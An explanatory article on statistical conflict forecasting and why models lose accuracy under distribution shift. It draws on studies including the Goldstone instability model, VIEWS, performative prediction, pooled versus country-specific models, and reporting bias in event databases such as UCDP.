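| Full democracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10 |
| Infant mortality (75th against 25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–15 |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | 22.0 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

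Factionalism means polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders counted low-level violence when identifying factionalism, so the model was partly using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of violence and protest, the effect of regime type barely changed.

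In the matched sample, the model correctly classified just over 80% of both onsets and controls. A harder test covered all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004. Goldstone and colleagues fitted the weights to data up to 1994 and ranked countries for 1995 by their inputs from 1993. They then added the data for 1995, ranked countries for 1996, and continued in this way through 2004. Of 21 onsets, 18 occurred in the riskiest fifth of the ranking and 14 in the riskiest tenth. The riskiest fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset. If each country-year in that fifth counts as a warning, only 7% of warnings were followed by an onset, but this is still useful because it is about four times the base rate of 1.7%.

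The model's weights were estimated without the later data, but Goldstone and colleagues had used data up to 2003 to choose the four variables and design the five regime categories. Only four of the 21 test onsets were new to them, because a later update had added these cases. The model put three of the four in the riskiest fifth. The 95% interval for three out of four runs from about 30% to 95%, so these cases provide very little evidence of how well the model forecasts new onsets.

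### The following ten years

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues retested the model on a later decade. The intervals below are approximate and based on the assumption that onsets are independent.

| Period | Onsets | In the riskiest fifth | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 21 | 18 | 85.7% | 65–95% |
| 2005–2014 | 17 | 6 | 35.3% | 17–59% |

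If the model's true hit rate had been the same in both decades, chance would produce a drop this large only about one time in 500. The interval for the later decade includes 20%, the hit rate expected from a random ranking. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because unrest spreads from country to country and onsets therefore aren't independent.

Bowlsby and colleagues checked the results without the Arab Uprisings and concluded that the uprisings don't explain the decline by themselves. Restoring a hit rate of 86% would require removing ten of the 11 missed onsets. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model rates full autocracy as the safest type of regime.

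Bowlsby and colleagues report that the coefficient on the model's strongest input, partial democracy with factionalism, fell from 3.50 to 0.34. A coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the odds of instability in such countries fell from about 33 times those in full autocracies to 1.4 times.

The second figure is very imprecise. Goldstone and colleagues estimated this coefficient from 117 onsets with a standard error of 0.51, and standard errors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. If the later estimate rests on 17 onsets, its standard error is about 1.3, and the coefficient could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.3 and 3.0. The effect likely fell substantially, but the data can't show that it vanished.

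### Concept shift or a favourable choice of model

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. This is concept shift, because the same regime type and infant mortality imply a different risk than before. The main alternative explanation for the lost accuracy is that the model was never as accurate as it appeared. Researchers who try many variables and keep the most accurate combination will keep some that fitted the old data by chance, so the model will be less accurate on new data even if the world stays the same.

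Selection must explain some of the drop, because Goldstone and colleagues had used 17 of the 21 onsets in the first test to choose the model's inputs. It less easily explains the model's uneven accuracy over time. They selected the model on data from 1955 to 2003, so selection should have inflated its accuracy throughout that period, but Bowlsby and colleagues found that accuracy varied a great deal and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test. Changing drivers would produce such variation, although with two or three onsets a year some of it must be noise.

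The other kinds of shift explain less. A pure label shift leaves the ranking intact, so it can't move onsets out of the riskiest fifth. Covariate shift could lower the hit rate if factional democracies became rarer and safer countries replaced them in the top fifth, but it wouldn't change the coefficient. Concept shift therefore probably caused a real loss of accuracy, though a smaller one than the fall from 86% to 35% suggests.

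Economists call a lasting change in a model's coefficients at some date a structural break. Comparing two decades can't distinguish a break from gradual drift, and a forecaster would have needed years to notice either. At 1.7 onsets a year, five onsets take about three years. A model with a true hit rate of 86% would miss three or more of the five only 2% of the time, so three misses would be a strong warning. But a model whose hit rate had already fallen to 35% would have about a one in four chance of missing fewer than three, so the forecaster could still overlook the decline.

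Bowlsby and colleagues also examined a model of armed conflict from Hegre and co-authors' 2013 paper, *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*. Its accuracy varied too, but with the opposite pattern over time, which counts against the idea that political violence in general became less predictable after 2004. The two models use different inputs and predict different outcomes.

### Why ongoing wars stay predictable

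Hegre and co-authors predicted whether a country would be in conflict, an outcome that includes conflicts already under way. Bowlsby and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for that outcome from two lags of conflict, with no information on regimes, incomes or neighbours.

Suppose 90% of wars continue into the next year, 2% of peaceful countries enter a war each year, and the number of wars holds steady. A rule that predicts that each country will stay as it was last year then correctly classifies 90% of war-years and 98% of peaceful years. Its AUROC is the average of the two, 0.94. But the rule gives the same score to every country that was at peace last year, so its AUROC for predicting onsets among them is 0.5.

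If every cause of war changed but wars still started at the same rate and lasted as long, the rule's score would stay at 0.94, because the rule never used those causes. Wars persist because armies exist, grievances accumulate and neither side can easily stop. An onset model cannot rely on this persistence, since it has to find the few peaceful countries that are about to enter conflict, using conditions whose relationship to war may have changed. A model can therefore have a high AUROC for all conflict and still fail completely at predicting onsets.

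Operational systems rely heavily on persistence too. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project that publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with the deaths of the year before. The forecast looks like a blurred map of those earlier deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such cells. This is a single example, and the paper presents ShapeFinder's forecast as the better one. Still, one would expect this blurring from a model that has learned that violence mostly stays where it is.

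In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a model that always predicted no change beat most entries on common measures. Results were similar in the later competition, this time for months that were still in the future when teams submitted their forecasts. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that, as of February 2025, the Conflictology benchmark, which uses each place's recent record as its forecast, led the rankings for both countries and grid cells.

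### Forecasts checked against later events

Forecasts published in advance avoid the selection problem, because nobody can choose a model for its fit to years that haven't happened. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) compared forecasts that Hegre and co-authors had released in 2011 with events from 2010 to 2018. They judge the forecasts reasonably accurate, though worse for minor conflicts than for major ones, and say the model missed some broad regional shifts. Two of them had helped produce the forecasts, but the forecasts were on the public record.

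The model's original validation used data up to 2000 to forecast conflict in 2007–2009. With a cut-off of 30% probability, the model correctly predicted 79% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of peaceful cases. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) reports figures of nearly 70% and 3.5% for 2010–2018. With a cut-off of 50%, the model correctly predicted only 30% of wars. It missed Libya and Syria in 2011 but correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso. Nygård and colleagues say the model is better at identifying which countries will have a war than at predicting when one will start.

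At the 30% cut-off, hits and false alarms both fell. This pattern fits probabilities that were too low overall better than it fits a failure to rank countries by risk. The model had predicted that the share of countries with internal conflict would keep falling, but the number of conflicts rose to a record in 2025. So part of the model's error looks like label shift, which a forecaster could correct with an up-to-date base rate.

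VIEWS is a more favourable case. According to Hegre (2020), its live forecasts for Africa from July 2018 to December 2019 did well compared with its earlier test on 2015–2017. But eighteen months is a short period, and part of the task was predicting near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is easier than the rest.

*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) traces a drop in accuracy to particular places. The model missed the spread of conflict in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and it raised false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria, where violence declined. The paper argues that the long-term danger in Nigeria never went away, because the jihadist group Boko Haram retreated only temporarily in 2015. On this view, the false alarms identified real risk that happened not to produce violence. That may be right, but the same argument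 could excuse almost any false alarm, and only a longer record can test it.

Accuracy also falls as forecasts reach further ahead, which is easy to mistake for drift. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports such a decline for HydraNet, a neural network that predicts several types of violence, with the most erratic results for one-sided violence. If a model's training ends in December and it forecasts the next 36 months, the time since training and the forecast distance increase together, so the test can't separate their effects. To measure the effect of time since training alone, one would keep the weights fixed, feed in new data each month and always forecast the same distance ahead.

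### Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza

The major wars that began or escalated in 2022 and 2023 fit poorly into a model like that of Goldstone and colleagues. The model forecasts civil wars, regime changes and genocides, whereas Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an attack by another state. Its list of episodes shows those in Sudan (from 1983) and Israel (from 1987) as ongoing when the data ended, so neither country was eligible for an onset forecast. In 2023, violence escalated hugely in Sudan and Gaza, which both had long records of violence. A country ranking could have placed both near the top in any recent year without indicating when the violence would escalate or by how much.

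According to an essay in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, quantitative tools contributed little to forecasting the war in Ukraine, despite investments such as the German foreign ministry's early-warning tool PREVIEW. People did better in the final weeks. Hanania, a commentator who posted his own forecasts at the time, records that the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, rose from 49% on 2 February 2022 to 83% on 21 February. He was promoting his own record, and forecasting three weeks ahead is much easier than forecasting two years ahead. Still, the comparison suggests that the models lacked information people could use, such as troop movements and diplomatic statements, which data on regime types and infant mortality do not include.

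Models can track a war once it is under way. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* uses August 2024 to July 2025 as its test period, when the most deaths occurred in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537) and Sudan (10,506). All four wars were already in progress, so a good score for those months is no evidence that a model could have predicted their start.

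Even forecasts that are updated monthly tend to lag behind changes in violence. In its outlook for 2026, PRIO says that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative side. The system projected fewer deaths for 2026 in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and Sudan than UCDP had already recorded for 2025. There was reason to expect less violence in Gaza, where a ceasefire had begun in October 2025, but the projected toll for Sudan more than doubled within a month as the fighting got worse. Monthly updates make such quick corrections possible, but only after the violence has started to rise.

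### When forecasts change what happens

So far the world has changed for its own reasons. A forecast can also cause a shift, because governments and aid agencies act on it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the formal treatment that Perdomo and co-authors proposed in 2020. Let θ be the parameters of a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people deploy that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

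PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[loss(f_θ(x), y)]

Ordinary training minimises loss on a fixed distribution. Here, a change in θ also changes the distribution.

Suppose 100 places each have a 60% risk of violence if nobody intervenes. A model correctly learns this and issues 100 warnings. Mediators and peacekeepers respond, which halves the risk, and violence breaks out in 30 places instead of 60. In a standard evaluation, the model would appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although its warnings prevented 30 outbreaks. A model retrained on these outcomes then learns that such places have a 30% risk. If agencies respond only to risks above 50%, they now stay away, and violence again breaks out in 60 places.

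In this example, the model caused concept shift, because the relation between inputs and outcome changed while the inputs stayed the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which each retrained model changes the distribution again and soon needs retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also treats deployment, changed data and retraining as a loop.

How people respond determines whether the forecasts converge. If they act in proportion to the published risk p, so that the actual risk becomes 0.6 − 0.5p, a forecast of 60% again produces a risk of 30%. Repeated retraining now gives forecasts of 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, converging on 40%. A forecast of 40% matches the risk after publication, but it is still wrong for an agency that wants to know the risk without intervention, which is 60%. It also leads to 40 onsets, ten more than the less accurate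 forecast of 60%.

Forecasts can also increase the risk they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. A published warning of civil war could similarly make war more likely by driving away investors or prompting a government to arrest its opponents.

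The Goldstone model's decline shows little sign of such effects. The CIA funded the work, so officials may well have acted on its warnings, and successful prevention would lower the share of onsets in the riskiest fifth of countries. But halving the 18 onsets there would only have reduced the share from 86% to 75%. Onsets outside the riskiest fifth also rose from three to 11, which preventing wars in flagged countries can't explain. Distinguishing prevented wars from false alarms would require records of who received each warning and what they did, along with similar places that received no warning.

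### Whether theory makes models last longer

If the relationships in old data are unstable, inputs that reflect causes of war might remain more predictive than inputs that merely correlate with it. In 2020, Blair and Sambanis used their model of civil war onset to argue for basing forecasts on theory. Beger, Morgan and Ward challenged their findings in 2021, and Blair and Sambanis replied. The original test included only 11 onsets, too few to settle the dispute.

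Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, ran a more recent comparison on communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and forecast violence in 2020 for each three-month period and half-degree grid cell. All the models used population density and night-time lights. Some added environmental inputs such as rainfall and soil moisture, some added governance inputs such as trust in local leaders, and some added the record of past conflict.

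Both groups of theory-based inputs improved Mittermaier and Gottwick's forecasts when the models had no record of past violence. When they added that record, the theory-based inputs made no real difference, and repeated runs of the same model often differed more than different models did. They explain that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government. They add that a model trained only on past violence will miss conflict that erupts somewhere for the first time, so theory may still help predict onsets. Since their test year came directly after the training data, the experiment can't show which inputs would stay useful for a decade.

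Evidence from the older models is mixed on whether inputs chosen on theoretical grounds keep their predictive power. Hegre and co-authors chose poverty, education, demography and conflict history on the basis of existing research, and their forecasts held up fairly well for nine years. Goldstone and colleagues also had a theory, that divisions among elites paralyse governments and give rebels their chance, and they took the predictive power of factionalism as support for it. But the coefficient on factionalism fell from 3.50 to 0.34. They had picked this input from many candidates because it predicted well, so its decline may reflect how they selected inputs more than a flaw in the theory. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that a prediction exercise is weak evidence for or against a theory of why instability occurs, since the result can depend on the decade chosen for the test.

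## Differences between countries and between phases of a conflict

Applying a model to another country can change the data distribution, even if no time has passed. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Sudan, Russia and Mexico each had between 10,000 and 10,600 conflict deaths in the twelve months from August 2024. Sudan was in a civil war, Russia was fighting Ukraine, and in Mexico drug cartels were fighting each other. A forecaster who pools the three countries in one dataset treats them as draws from a single distribution, although the conditions that lead to violence probably differ between them.

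Pooling countries creates a mixture. If w_c is the share of rows from country c, the pooled distribution is P(x, y) = Σ w_c P_c(x, y), and the relation between inputs and outcome in the pooled data is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) P_c(y | x)

where P(c | x) is the probability that a row with inputs x comes from country c. When the same inputs imply different risks in different countries, ordinary training learns a compromise, weighted towards the countries that supply most of the rows with those inputs. The compromise can be right on average and wrong in every country.

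### What a pooled score measures

Suppose a forecaster tests a model on 100 months from each of two countries. Violence occurs in 50% of months in country A and 2% in country B. The model scores every month at its country's average, which is 0.5 in A and 0.02 in B. All months within a country have the same score, so the AUROC within each country is 0.5.

The pooled AUROC compares a random violent month with a random peaceful month, each drawn from the two countries combined. Country A has 50 of the 52 violent months, and country B has 98 of the 148 peaceful months.

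| Violent month from | Peaceful month from | Share of pairs | Credit per pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 63.7% | 1 | 0.637 |
| A | A | 32.5% | 0.5 | 0.162 |
| B | B | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| B | A | 1.3% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.81, which many forecasters would call very good, even though the model has learned only that A is more violent than B and can't distinguish one month from another.

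The pooled score also barely depends on how well the model ranks months within the peaceful country, B. Ranking B's months perfectly would raise the score by only 0.013. A model could even rank months within both countries worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.3 in each, and still get a pooled score of 0.74 if it put every month in A above every month in B. Calculating the AUROC separately for each country avoids these problems, but it only works for countries that had both violent and peaceful months.

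Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 could predict, using only what it had learned in training, whether the next month in a country would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. Its accuracy ranged from 17% in Somalia to 75% in Sudan. In Sudan, however, the average precision and recall over the four labels were 18.6% and 25%, exactly the values that result from giving every month the same label.

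### Hot spots in Colombia and Indonesia

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, by Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2019), focuses on the difference between predicting where conflict will occur and predicting when. They chose Colombia and Indonesia because both had unusually good local data, so a failure to predict conflict there would be informative.

The Indonesian data combined records of violence from 1998 to 2014, which coders had compiled from 120 local newspapers, with more than 400 other variables for about 2,000 subdistricts. The Colombian data covered 1,023 municipalities and included more than 350 variables. The Colombian records ran from 1988 to 2005 and came from 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests, whose reports were crucial for remote areas.

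Bazzi and colleagues trained LASSO (a logistic regression that sets most weights to zero), random forests, boosted decision trees and neural networks, and combined the four in a weighted average. They tested the models on each year from 2008 to 2014 in Indonesia and from 1998 to 2005 in Colombia, training on all earlier years each time. The table gives the AUROC of the weighted average, first with all inputs and then with only those that stay constant in the data, such as terrain, remoteness and ethnic composition.

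| Outcome in the next year | Indonesia, all inputs | Indonesia, constant inputs | Colombia, all inputs | Colombia, constant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 0.814 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.830 |
| Five or more incidents | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.875 |
| Escalation | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.768 |

The models were very good at finding hot spots, the places with five or more incidents. LASSO did about as well as the more complex methods.

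Escalation means that the number of incidents rose from the previous year by at least one standard deviation (4.7 incidents in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia). The models predicted escalation with an AUROC of 0.84, but inputs that stay constant from year to year give almost the same score, even though they contain no information about which year violence will rise. This is probably because a place with ten incidents a year often gains or loses five, whereas a place with none rarely gains five. The models therefore seem to have identified the volatile places, much as the model in the two-country example identified the violent country.

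At the cut-off meant to maximise accuracy, the combined model caught only about 5% of escalations in each country. At a much lower cut-off, it caught 96% of escalations in Indonesia but also flagged 68% of the cases without one. Only 3.3% of cases had an escalation, so fewer than one flag in 20 was correct.

Bazzi and colleagues then predicted how far each year's count would deviate from that place's past average, to remove the differences between places. The combined model explained about 1% of this variation in Indonesia. In Colombia it did worse than a constant prediction.

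Bazzi and colleagues extend their negative conclusion to new outbreaks, but their measure covers escalations better. They found no natural definition of onset for such small areas, so they used the rise in incidents to measure both outbreaks and escalations. This measure counts an increase from 20 incidents to 25 but not a first killing in a quiet village.

Bazzi and colleagues also trained models on a random half of the places in each country and predicted violence in the other half over the same years. The scores were close to those for the year-ahead test, with an AUROC of 0.94 for hot spots in Indonesia and 0.92 in Colombia. Since the halves were random, many test places had neighbours in the training data. Weather and commodity prices improved predictions more in this test than in the year-ahead test. They suggest that a short training period may contain no shocks like those of the test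 year, which would be a covariate shift.

No model in the study was trained in one country and tested in the other. Such a test would need a common outcome, but the Indonesian data cover ethnic, electoral and resource disputes, among others, while the Colombian data cover attacks and clashes involving the army, guerrillas and paramilitaries. Terrain and remoteness were useful predictors in both countries, but the same terrain need not imply the same risk in each. Bazzi and colleagues think that basic hot spot prediction is probably feasible in many countries. Their results support this for countries with local records of violence to train on, but don't show whether a model could predict hot spots without such records.

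### Onset after a long peace

The risk of conflict varies at least as much with the time since a country's last conflict as it does between countries. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2019) found that the risk of conflict breaking out in the next quarter was above 30% just after a previous conflict had ended, and below 1% after ten years of peace. They call prediction after a long peace the hard problem. It matters most for prevention, because policymakers already know that a country just out of a war is in danger.

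They forecast two outcomes from UCDP data, any violence (at least one death in a quarter) and armed conflict (at least 50 deaths). The inputs were the shares of 15 topics in each country's news, drawn from 3.8 million articles, and indicators of whether the last conflict ended one quarter, two to four quarters, two to five years or six to ten years ago. For armed conflict, they also included an indicator of current lower-level violence. They trained a random forest on all data up to a given quarter and forecast the next, repeating this from 2000 to 2017. The table shows the AUROC of these forecasts.

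| Outcome and cases | News topics only | Conflict history only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violence, all cases | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Any violence, hard cases | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Armed conflict, all cases | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Armed conflict, hard cases | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For any violence, news appears to add nothing to conflict history in the first row, because history already separates recently violent countries from peaceful ones. But among countries with a long peace, the history indicators are the same for every country, and the score of 0.42 is statistically indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 0.30 to 0.57). For armed conflict, history still has some predictive value in hard cases, probably because the indicator for lower-level violence can still vary.

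Predictions based on news topics rank the hard cases well, but many warnings are still false alarms. For onsets of any violence within the next year, the area under the precision-recall curve falls from 0.48 for all cases to 0.08 for hard cases. For armed conflict, it falls from 0.51 to 0.09. At cut-offs that catch between 10% and 50% of hard onsets, roughly 10–20% of warnings are right, which is still far better than choosing countries at random.

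The random forest handles the two groups differently because its trees tend to split first on conflict history, which separates high from low risk most sharply, and use the news topics further down. The same rise in military news can therefore lead to different forecasts for a country that has just left a war and a country with a long peace. In hard cases the forest relies more on topics, including some that have nothing to do with violence. News about daily life, for example, is almost 30% less common before a hard onset than in other peaceful quarters.

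A logistic regression can't adjust its topic weights to a country's history, as a random forest can. Mueller and Rauh compared the two methods on hard cases of any violence. With news topics alone, the regression had an AUROC of 0.83 and the forest 0.84. Adding conflict history lowered the regression to 0.68 but left the forest at 0.83. One explanation is that once history accounts for the high risk after wars, the regression sets its topic weights mainly to distinguish among recently violent countries, where most onsets occur, and these weights work badly elsewhere. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the gap didn't appear for armed conflict. There, with both kinds of input, the regression scored 0.83 and the forest 0.84.

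### Why the two groups behave as separate environments

A drop in risk from 30% to 1% divides the odds of onset by more than 40. If recently violent and peaceful countries differed only in this way, the difference would be a label shift, and a model trained on one group would need only a new base rate to work in the other.

But the news before an onset also differs between the groups. Before a hard onset, military topics are about 1.3 times as common as in peaceful quarters, and before an onset in a country with a recent conflict, they are almost 1.6 times as common. Under a pure label shift, these figures would be equal. A plausible reason for the gap is that after a war, armed groups, weapons and commanders are still in place, and the main question is whether a truce will hold. In a country with a long peace, someone first has to organise an armed group, or the government has to start using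 force against its opponents.

Mueller and Rauh point out that countries also move between the groups, so a fixed label for each country would not capture the difference. Colombia in 2005 and Colombia after twenty quiet years would belong to different environments. If the inputs include last month's deaths, a model trained without data from a country can still forecast that the country's current war will continue. A good average score on countries left out of training may therefore come entirely from those already at war.

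### Tests on unseen countries

Forecasters usually test on a recent period, as Mittermaier and Gottwick describe, so the same countries appear in the training and test data. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* gives HydraNet's scores with and without the Middle East, but removing a region from the evaluation differs from removing it from the training data.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tests a forecasting system on countries that were not used to develop it. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, received two months of evidence about a country, including ACLED statistics, economic indicators and the scores of conventional forecasting models. The language model then predicted whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed 130% of a recent baseline.

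Nemkova and Indukuri tried several ways of prompting the model. In the simplest, it made a single forecast. In another, it reviewed its forecast before giving a final answer. In the most elaborate, it first identified the type of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then received an instruction written for that type. They evaluated these methods on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and then, unchanged, on 300 cases from 12 other countries. They scored the forecasts using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

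| Method | Five main countries | Twelve unseen countries |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.278 | 0.260 |
| General review | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Instruction for each kind of uncertainty | 0.379 | 0.280 |

The most elaborate method's score fell by about a quarter, and it no longer scored higher than the general review. Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that its fixed instructions suit the kinds of conflict they had in mind when they designed it. Distribution shift was one of the kinds of uncertainty the model could name, but two others accounted for 93% of its answers.

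F1 depends on the base rate of escalation, so the fall from 0.379 to 0.280 does not cleanly measure how much worse the method performs in a new country. In the five main countries, deaths escalated in 21% of cases. The reported scores imply that the elaborate method flagged about 68% of escalations and 50% of the other cases. If those two rates stayed the same, a base rate of 14% would be enough to lower F1 to 0.28. Escalation was so rare in five of the unseen countries that every method scored zero there.

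The 0.379 was also weak to begin with, since a rule that always predicts escalation would score 0.35 on the main countries. The figures for unseen countries come from a single run, whereas the others combine three. The 12 countries were new only to the people who designed the prompts, because the language model's training data presumably included a great deal about Israel, Syria and Colombia.

A more informative experiment would train a conventional model twice, with and without a country's own data, and compare the two versions on the same months in that country. The base rate would be the same for both, so the difference in performance would measure how much the local data helped. Evaluators could report this difference separately for countries at war, countries where a war recently ended and countries with a long peace. The same design would work within a country, for instance when a landmine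 model trained in one Colombian department is applied in another.

### When to pool countries

Conflict onsets are too rare to train a separate model for most countries. Mueller and Rauh counted 450 onsets of armed conflict in more than 190 countries over almost three decades, an average of two to three per country. Many countries had none, and a model trained only on data from one of them could learn nothing about how conflict starts.

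Pooling also makes sense if wars develop in similar ways. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) describes research that found recurring "life cycles" in African conflicts. In North and West Africa, violence often begins and ends in scattered places but tends to form clusters when it lasts for years. If that pattern is general, the first months of a new war may resemble those of other wars more than they resemble its own later years.

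Some relations seem to hold across countries. In *Regions at Risk*, Schutte (2016) predicted where violence would occur within ten African countries that had experienced insurgencies, and reported that geographic conditions allow predictions beyond the data used to fit the model. He also fitted a separate model for each country (*Supplementary Information*), and in all ten, longer travel time to a major city was associated with less violence.

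The coefficient on local wealth, however, was negative in four countries and positive in six, ranging from −8.13 in Guinea-Bissau to 12.61 in Sierra Leone. Wealth varies little within either country, so the effects are less extreme than the coefficients look. An increase of one standard deviation goes with roughly 40% fewer events in Guinea-Bissau and 65% more in Sierra Leone. A pooled model would have a single coefficient for both countries. Schutte warns that the estimates are biased because the models treat events as independent, so some of the variation between countries may not be real. He also extended his predictions to the Middle East but cautioned that conflicts there might follow quite different patterns.

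A separate model for each country is better than a pooled one only if the differences between countries are larger than the errors from having little data. Goldstone and colleagues' coefficient for factional democracies had a standard error of 0.51 with 117 onsets. With only four onsets, the standard error would be about 2.8. The pooled estimate would then be the better guess for a country unless that country's true coefficient differed from it by more than about 2.7, a 15-fold difference in the odds ratio. The figures for wealth show that differences that large are possible, but for onset a pooled model will usually be the safer choice.

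For predicting hot spots, training on one country's data can work better than pooling countries. In Colombia, about 370 municipalities had some violence in an average test year, enough to estimate how the predictors relate to violence there without Indonesian data.

Between these extremes, a forecaster can pool all countries but let the relations vary by phase, as the random forest does when it splits on conflict history. Each further split leaves fewer onsets to learn from. Regional models are another compromise, but Mittermaier and colleagues found that adding smaller models neither improved nor worsened their forecasts. Their system outperformed simple benchmarks because of its forecasts for regions where conflict had already been observed, so their results offer little evidence about which approach would work best in places still at peace.

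## Changes in how conflict is reported and coded

Forecasters usually treat the number of events in a database as the amount of violence that occurred. But an event enters the database only if somebody reports it, and a coder then finds the report and decides that it fits the database's definition. Any of these steps can change while the fighting stays the same. Let r be the recording probability, the chance that a true event ends up in the database. Then, on average,

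recorded events = true events × r

If 100 events occur and the share recorded, r, is 0.8, the database will contain about 80 of them. If another 100 occur but r falls to 0.4, perhaps because the government has shut down the internet, it will contain about 40, and violence will appear to have halved. Fifty events with r still at 0.8 would also produce about 40 records, so a forecaster who has only the database can't tell which happened.

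### What a model learns when recording is uneven

A fall in r that is the same everywhere does limited harm. If the probability of an event in a district with inputs x is p(x), the probability of a recorded event is r × p(x). For rare events this is close to a label shift, so the ranking of districts stays the same and a forecaster who knew the new r could correct the probabilities.

The problem is worse when r, the share of events that the database records, depends on one of the model's inputs. Suppose 100 events occur in districts with mobile phone coverage and 100 in an equal number of districts without it. If r is 0.8 with coverage and 0.4 without, the database will contain 80 events from the covered districts and 40 from the others, and a model will learn that coverage doubles the risk. Distance from a city and restrictions on the press can have the same effect. The model will then rate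 remote or press-restricted districts as safer than they are, and it will score better for doing so when tested against the same database.

If phone companies then extend coverage to the remaining districts, the model will forecast a doubling of violence there. Recorded events will double, although the number of attacks hasn't changed, and the forecast will look like a success. A shutdown lowers r in the covered districts but leaves the model's coverage map unchanged, so recorded violence halves for the same x. This is concept shift, even though the war hasn't changed. Most forecasting models also use recent recorded violence as an input, so the shutdown lowers their forecasts for later months too. When reporting recovers, the rise in recorded violence looks like a sudden escalation, although none took place.

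### Mobile coverage and reported attacks

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for this bias by comparing international news reports with a military dataset that doesn't depend on the news and contains almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to be reported. Mobile coverage seemed to increase violence when he used only the reported attacks, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military data. In the abstract of the journal version, Weidmann (2016) more cautiously attributes the apparent effect in part to higher reporting rates.

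The finding casts doubt on a 2013 study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?* quotes their estimate that extending coverage to a grid cell raises the probability of a conflict event there by 50% in one statistical model and by nearly 300% in another. Reporting alone could produce the smaller figure if r were 0.6 with coverage and 0.4 without. For the larger figure, r would have to be almost four times as high with coverage as without. Since r cannot exceed 1, it could be at most slightly above 0.25 without coverage.

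Weidmann also devised a test for places without military records. It relies on the fact that an attack that kills 20 people will make the news almost anywhere, whereas a single killing may not. If each death has an independent 20% chance of leading to a report, an event with k deaths is recorded with probability 1 − 0.8^k, which is 20% for one death and 99% for 20. If the chance per death falls to 10%, the probability halves for one death but falls only to 88% for 20. An effect that comes from reporting should therefore shrink among the deadliest events, as the phone effect in the African data did. But a real effect would also shrink if phones helped insurgents more with small ambushes than with large battles.

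Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied with several sensitivity analyses in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). The test sorts events by number of deaths, and many events have the same number, so the result may depend on how ties are ordered. When Hollenbach and Pierskalla sorted events by the best estimate of deaths and broke ties using the high estimate, they saw no sign of reporting bias.

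The evidence for bias is stronger in Afghanistan, which had an independent record, than in Africa. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* (2017) finds that access to phones and the internet improved reporting in Africa from 2008 to 2010, but it measures how precisely each record dates an event, which can't show how many events are missing. In Afghanistan, the true effect of phones may even be the reverse of what media data suggest. *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* (Gonzalez 2020) finds that cell phone coverage reduced insurgent violence there, possibly because phones let civilians pass information to the government.

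### How much of the Kosovo war UCDP recorded

The share of deaths that UCDP recorded can be calculated for Kosovo because two human rights organisations compiled the Kosovo Memory Book, a list of victims by name that probably omits fewer than 1% of deaths. It contains almost 11,000 killings from January 1998 to June 1999. UCDP's best estimates for the same period add up to 3,629 deaths, about a third of that number, and its high estimates add up to 8,801, about 80%.

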